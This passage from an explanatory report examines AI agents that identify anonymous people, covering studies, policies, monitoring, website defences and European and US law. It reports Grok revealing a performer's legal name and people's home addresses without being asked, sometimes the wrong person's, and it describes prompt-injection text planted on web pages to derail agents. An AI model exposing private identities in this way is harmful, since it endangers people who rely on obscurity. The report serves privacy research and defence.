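Knowing the purpose also wouldn't always settle whether the model should comply, because some people have good reasons to identify others. In one InferLink scenario, a shop wants to know whether its anonymous reviewers really bought the products. In another, it suspects one customer of posting anonymous praise to push up a product's ratings. Both are plausible fraud investigations that require the linkage the privacy prompt forbids. Someone who wanted to punish a customer for a bad review could send nearly the same request, and the model would have no way to check the stated reason.

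Journalists face the same obstacle. Meineck and Dachwitz's team traced phones to their owners to show what data brokers were selling, and an agent that refused all such work could not have helped them. People also investigate themselves. Several of Chen and colleagues' volunteers used their profiles to ask websites to erase information, and the websites removed the original pages and later the copies.

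Daniel Paleka, who worked on the forum-account study, told CyberScoop that he doesn't generally want AI to limit its users but considers this an exception, because the user's freedom ends where another person's begins. He expects insurers and background-check companies to be very interested in the technology. Such companies may have a lawful purpose and still act in ways the people they investigate would object to, so a rule that only separates criminal requests from legitimate ones would miss much of the problem.

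### Text planted to confuse an agent

People can also try to mislead agents. An earlier study proposed that people add text to their own web pages, either instructions for an AI to ignore its task or invented facts about themselves. Chen and colleagues tested both methods, separately and together, against IcebergExplorer with four models. The highest success rate was 0.23%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three models were never affected.

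IcebergExplorer's repeated checks may explain part of the failure, because each check is another point at which a planted command can be lost. Developers also train models to resist prompt injection as a safety measure, and the better this training works, the less a planted command can protect a page's owner.

Another limit is that people can plant the text only on pages they control. For other pages, Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from photographs and documents, avoid automatically linking one person's profiles, and print initials instead of full names in announcements such as award lists. They didn't test how much any of these steps would reduce what an agent finds.

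### Grok and the developers' rules

On 19 February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok gave out the legal name and birthdate of an adult performer who works under a stage name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, nobody had asked for this information. Impersonation accounts and reposts of stolen content under the legal name reportedly followed. CyberScoop reports that Grok revealed a name and address, not a birthdate, and that the performer had used the stage name since 2012. The performer said that the legal name became public only through Grok and that other AI tools then spread it.

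It isn't clear whether this was an inference attack, because no one has published how Grok got the name. It may have combined several clues or found a single obscure page. Either way, the performer lost their practical obscurity, and refusing harmful requests would not have prevented this, because no one had made one.

Two months earlier, reporters had tested Grok on private individuals. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that they entered 33 names, sometimes with only the word "address". Ten requests produced the person's current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok gave addresses and other details of different people, often with similar names, which could send a stalker to the wrong person's home. Grok refused outright only once, and it often gave phone numbers and lists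 of relatives without being asked.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, whereas Chen and colleagues found no refusals in their test. A request for a private person's address is easier to recognise as dangerous than a request for an academic's profile, which may explain the difference. The products may also have changed between the two tests.

OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found this clause in the July 2026 version. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* prohibits tracking people's online activities or movements without notice or consent, and bars using agents to compile profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. xAI's terms also prohibit violating a person's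 privacy, so written rules don't explain why Grok behaved differently.

Such clauses don't make clear whether they cover inference, because an agent may derive private information by combining public pages that individually contain none. Read strictly, OpenAI's clause would also bar a reporter from investigating someone without that person's consent.

The rules also work only if the developer or the model can detect violations. The Swiss location agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated people who had consented, but a model can't verify consent. Thees and colleagues haven't published their prompts, so outsiders can't tell what the model was told about the participants. They also warn that their results depend on the safety filters of the model version they used.

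### Limits on websites

A website that doesn't want agents to collect data about people can make its pages harder to reach.

A rate limit caps how many pages a visitor can open in a given time. If a directory allows 100 lookups a day per account, an attacker with 10,000 targets would need 100 days with one account, or one day with 100 accounts. A stalker with a single target would not reach the limit. So rate limits slow down mass identification but don't protect someone an attacker has already singled out.

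A login wall shows pages only to registered users, which keeps those pages out of most search results. It also lets the website suspend an attacker's account. But an attacker can register if registration is open to anyone, and archives may hold copies of pages from before the website required a login.

Websites that limit scraping try to distinguish programs from people, for example by measuring how fast they request pages or by setting a puzzle. Some sites also publish a file, robots.txt, listing pages that programs should not visit, but programs can ignore it. Agents often don't need to visit the site, because a search service has already collected its text.

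The main agent studies didn't measure how well any of these limits work. *AgentDoxx* came closest by removing the subjects' original forum from the search results, but the best agents still named almost half of the subjects. Hiding one source is therefore weak protection for people who appear in many places.

Deleting a page may not remove its contents from AI search tools. Chen and colleagues found cases in which these tools still showed profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. They reported the problems to the platforms, but some never replied and only one indicated that it intended to act. They also reviewed ten large social platforms and found that five openly stated that their AI features use what members publish.

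### Watching accounts and search results

A developer that hosts a model can look for patterns across a customer's requests, which a model judging each request separately cannot do. An account that investigates 10,000 people in a month stands out even if every request looks harmless. Developers act on such evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a social media monitoring tool.

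Small attacks are much harder to spot. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are attempts to identify someone, and that a monitoring program catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary sessions. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 ordinary sessions, so a reviewer would read about 112 sessions for each attack found. Many of those sessions would contain private matters, so the monitoring would itself intrude on people's privacy.

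Wen and Li argue that developers should check what an agent retrieves as well as what it answers. With the privacy instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have passed a test based only on correct names in its answers, although the right name was in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Wen and Li didn't build or test a monitor, however. One that worked on real traffic would have to recognise which of the many names in an agent's search results belonged to someone meant to stay anonymous. It would also need to store those results, creating another sensitive record that someone could steal.

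Developers don't yet share a standard for such tests. On 1 October 2026, MLCommons, the consortium behind a widely used set of AI speed tests, published a draft catalogue of privacy risks from agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* that the draft sorts 25 risks into five domains and sets out six stages for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. The draft is not binding, and the group hopes to turn it into benchmarks in 2027.

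The working group warns that agents can compromise privacy through their tools even when their answers are secure, which is consistent with the results from *AgentDoxx*. The group's stated goal is data minimisation, where an agent uses only the data it needs for what the user intends. An agent that links customers to anonymous reviews without being asked would go against this principle. The principle is less useful against deliberate attacks, because the user intends the identification and every search serves that purpose.

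### Models that anyone can run

Refusals, account bans and logs are less effective against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Kimi K3 usually followed the privacy instruction in *AgentDoxx*, but anyone can download the model and run it without that instruction.

Thees and colleagues think that models with 30 to 65 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on widely available hardware, could plausibly carry out the structured stages of their location attack. An attacker using such a model would pay no model fees and leave no record with a developer. The researchers haven't tested this.

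A search company can still see an agent's queries when the model runs locally. All the search-enabled agents in *AgentDoxx* used the same commercial search service, and the company behind such a service could limit or review its customers' queries. This moves part of the responsibility from model developers to search companies and websites. However, search companies and websites can't see an attack that uses only the model's memory.

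### What "reasonably likely" means in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable people. Recital 26, an explanatory passage of the law, contains the same "reasonably likely" test that the British regulator applies. The test takes into account cost, time and available technology. The law does not cover data that counts as anonymous under this test, so its holder can sell it freely.

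Agents change all three factors. Thees and colleagues conclude from their Swiss location test that agents strengthen the case for treating location traces as personal data, and they criticise brokers for selling them as anonymous. The argument is strong for a whole dataset, since a buyer could try to identify the owner of every phone in it. It is weaker for any single trace, because 18 of the 43 participants couldn't be individually identified from public sources at any price the researchers considered.

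The EU's Court of Justice has refined the test in several cases. In *Breyer* (2016), which concerned the internet addresses of website visitors, it held that a means of identifying someone isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. Agents weaken the argument about effort because they make identification easier, but the argument about legal prohibition still applies. A developer's terms of use, however, are a contract and not a law.

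In *IAB Europe* (2024), the case Thees and colleagues cite, the Court held that a code storing a person's advertising choices can be personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. This applied even though the industry body that designed the code couldn't make the link without information from its members.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025), by contrast, somewhat narrows what counts as personal data. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent a consulting firm comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data can be personal for the agency, which has the key to the codes, without being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the writers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

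An approach that depends on who holds the data works best when holders differ greatly in their ability to identify the writer. A recipient without the key is at a large disadvantage when the key is the only way to do so. But if the comments themselves contain enough clues, any recipient with a web-searching agent might identify the writer without it. Recipients would then have to test whether the text itself reveals the writer's identity, and repeat the test as agents improve. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, is preparing more specific advice, and its data-protection committee produced draft guidelines on privacy in systems based on language models in May 2026.

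European law also applies to the attacker. Anyone who compiles a dossier on a living person is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, unless the activity is purely personal or domestic. Member states must make exceptions for journalism. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 goes further by making it a crime to re-identify de-identified data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The Act allows defences for preventing crime, journalism in the public interest and testing whether the de-identification works. These exceptions cover most of the legitimate uses described above. A court can examine someone's purpose, which a model can't do in the same way, but it acts only after the identification has happened and someone has discovered it.

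### Data brokers in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Harrison Dupré notes that data brokers' databases of people's addresses and phone numbers mostly operate in a legal grey area without breaking federal privacy law. Agents make these databases more useful by comparing them with social media, employers' websites and school records. *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman's January 2026 analysis for the privacy group EPIC, therefore urged chatbot companies not to fuel harassment with brokers' data.

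Federal rules cover particular buyers and uses. A 2024 law bars brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts reports that companies sell for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying that act to many more brokers, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The federal orders against location brokers, such as the one proposed for Kochava, bind only the companies they name.

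Some states have gone further. Six ban the sale of precise location data, and California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker instead of writing to hundreds of companies. From August 2026, the act requires brokers to check for new requests at least every 45 days. It doesn't cover information that brokers lawfully take from government records, such as voter files. If Ruth Calder lived in California, she could have a broker delete her phone's location history, but her entry in the electricians' register would remain public.
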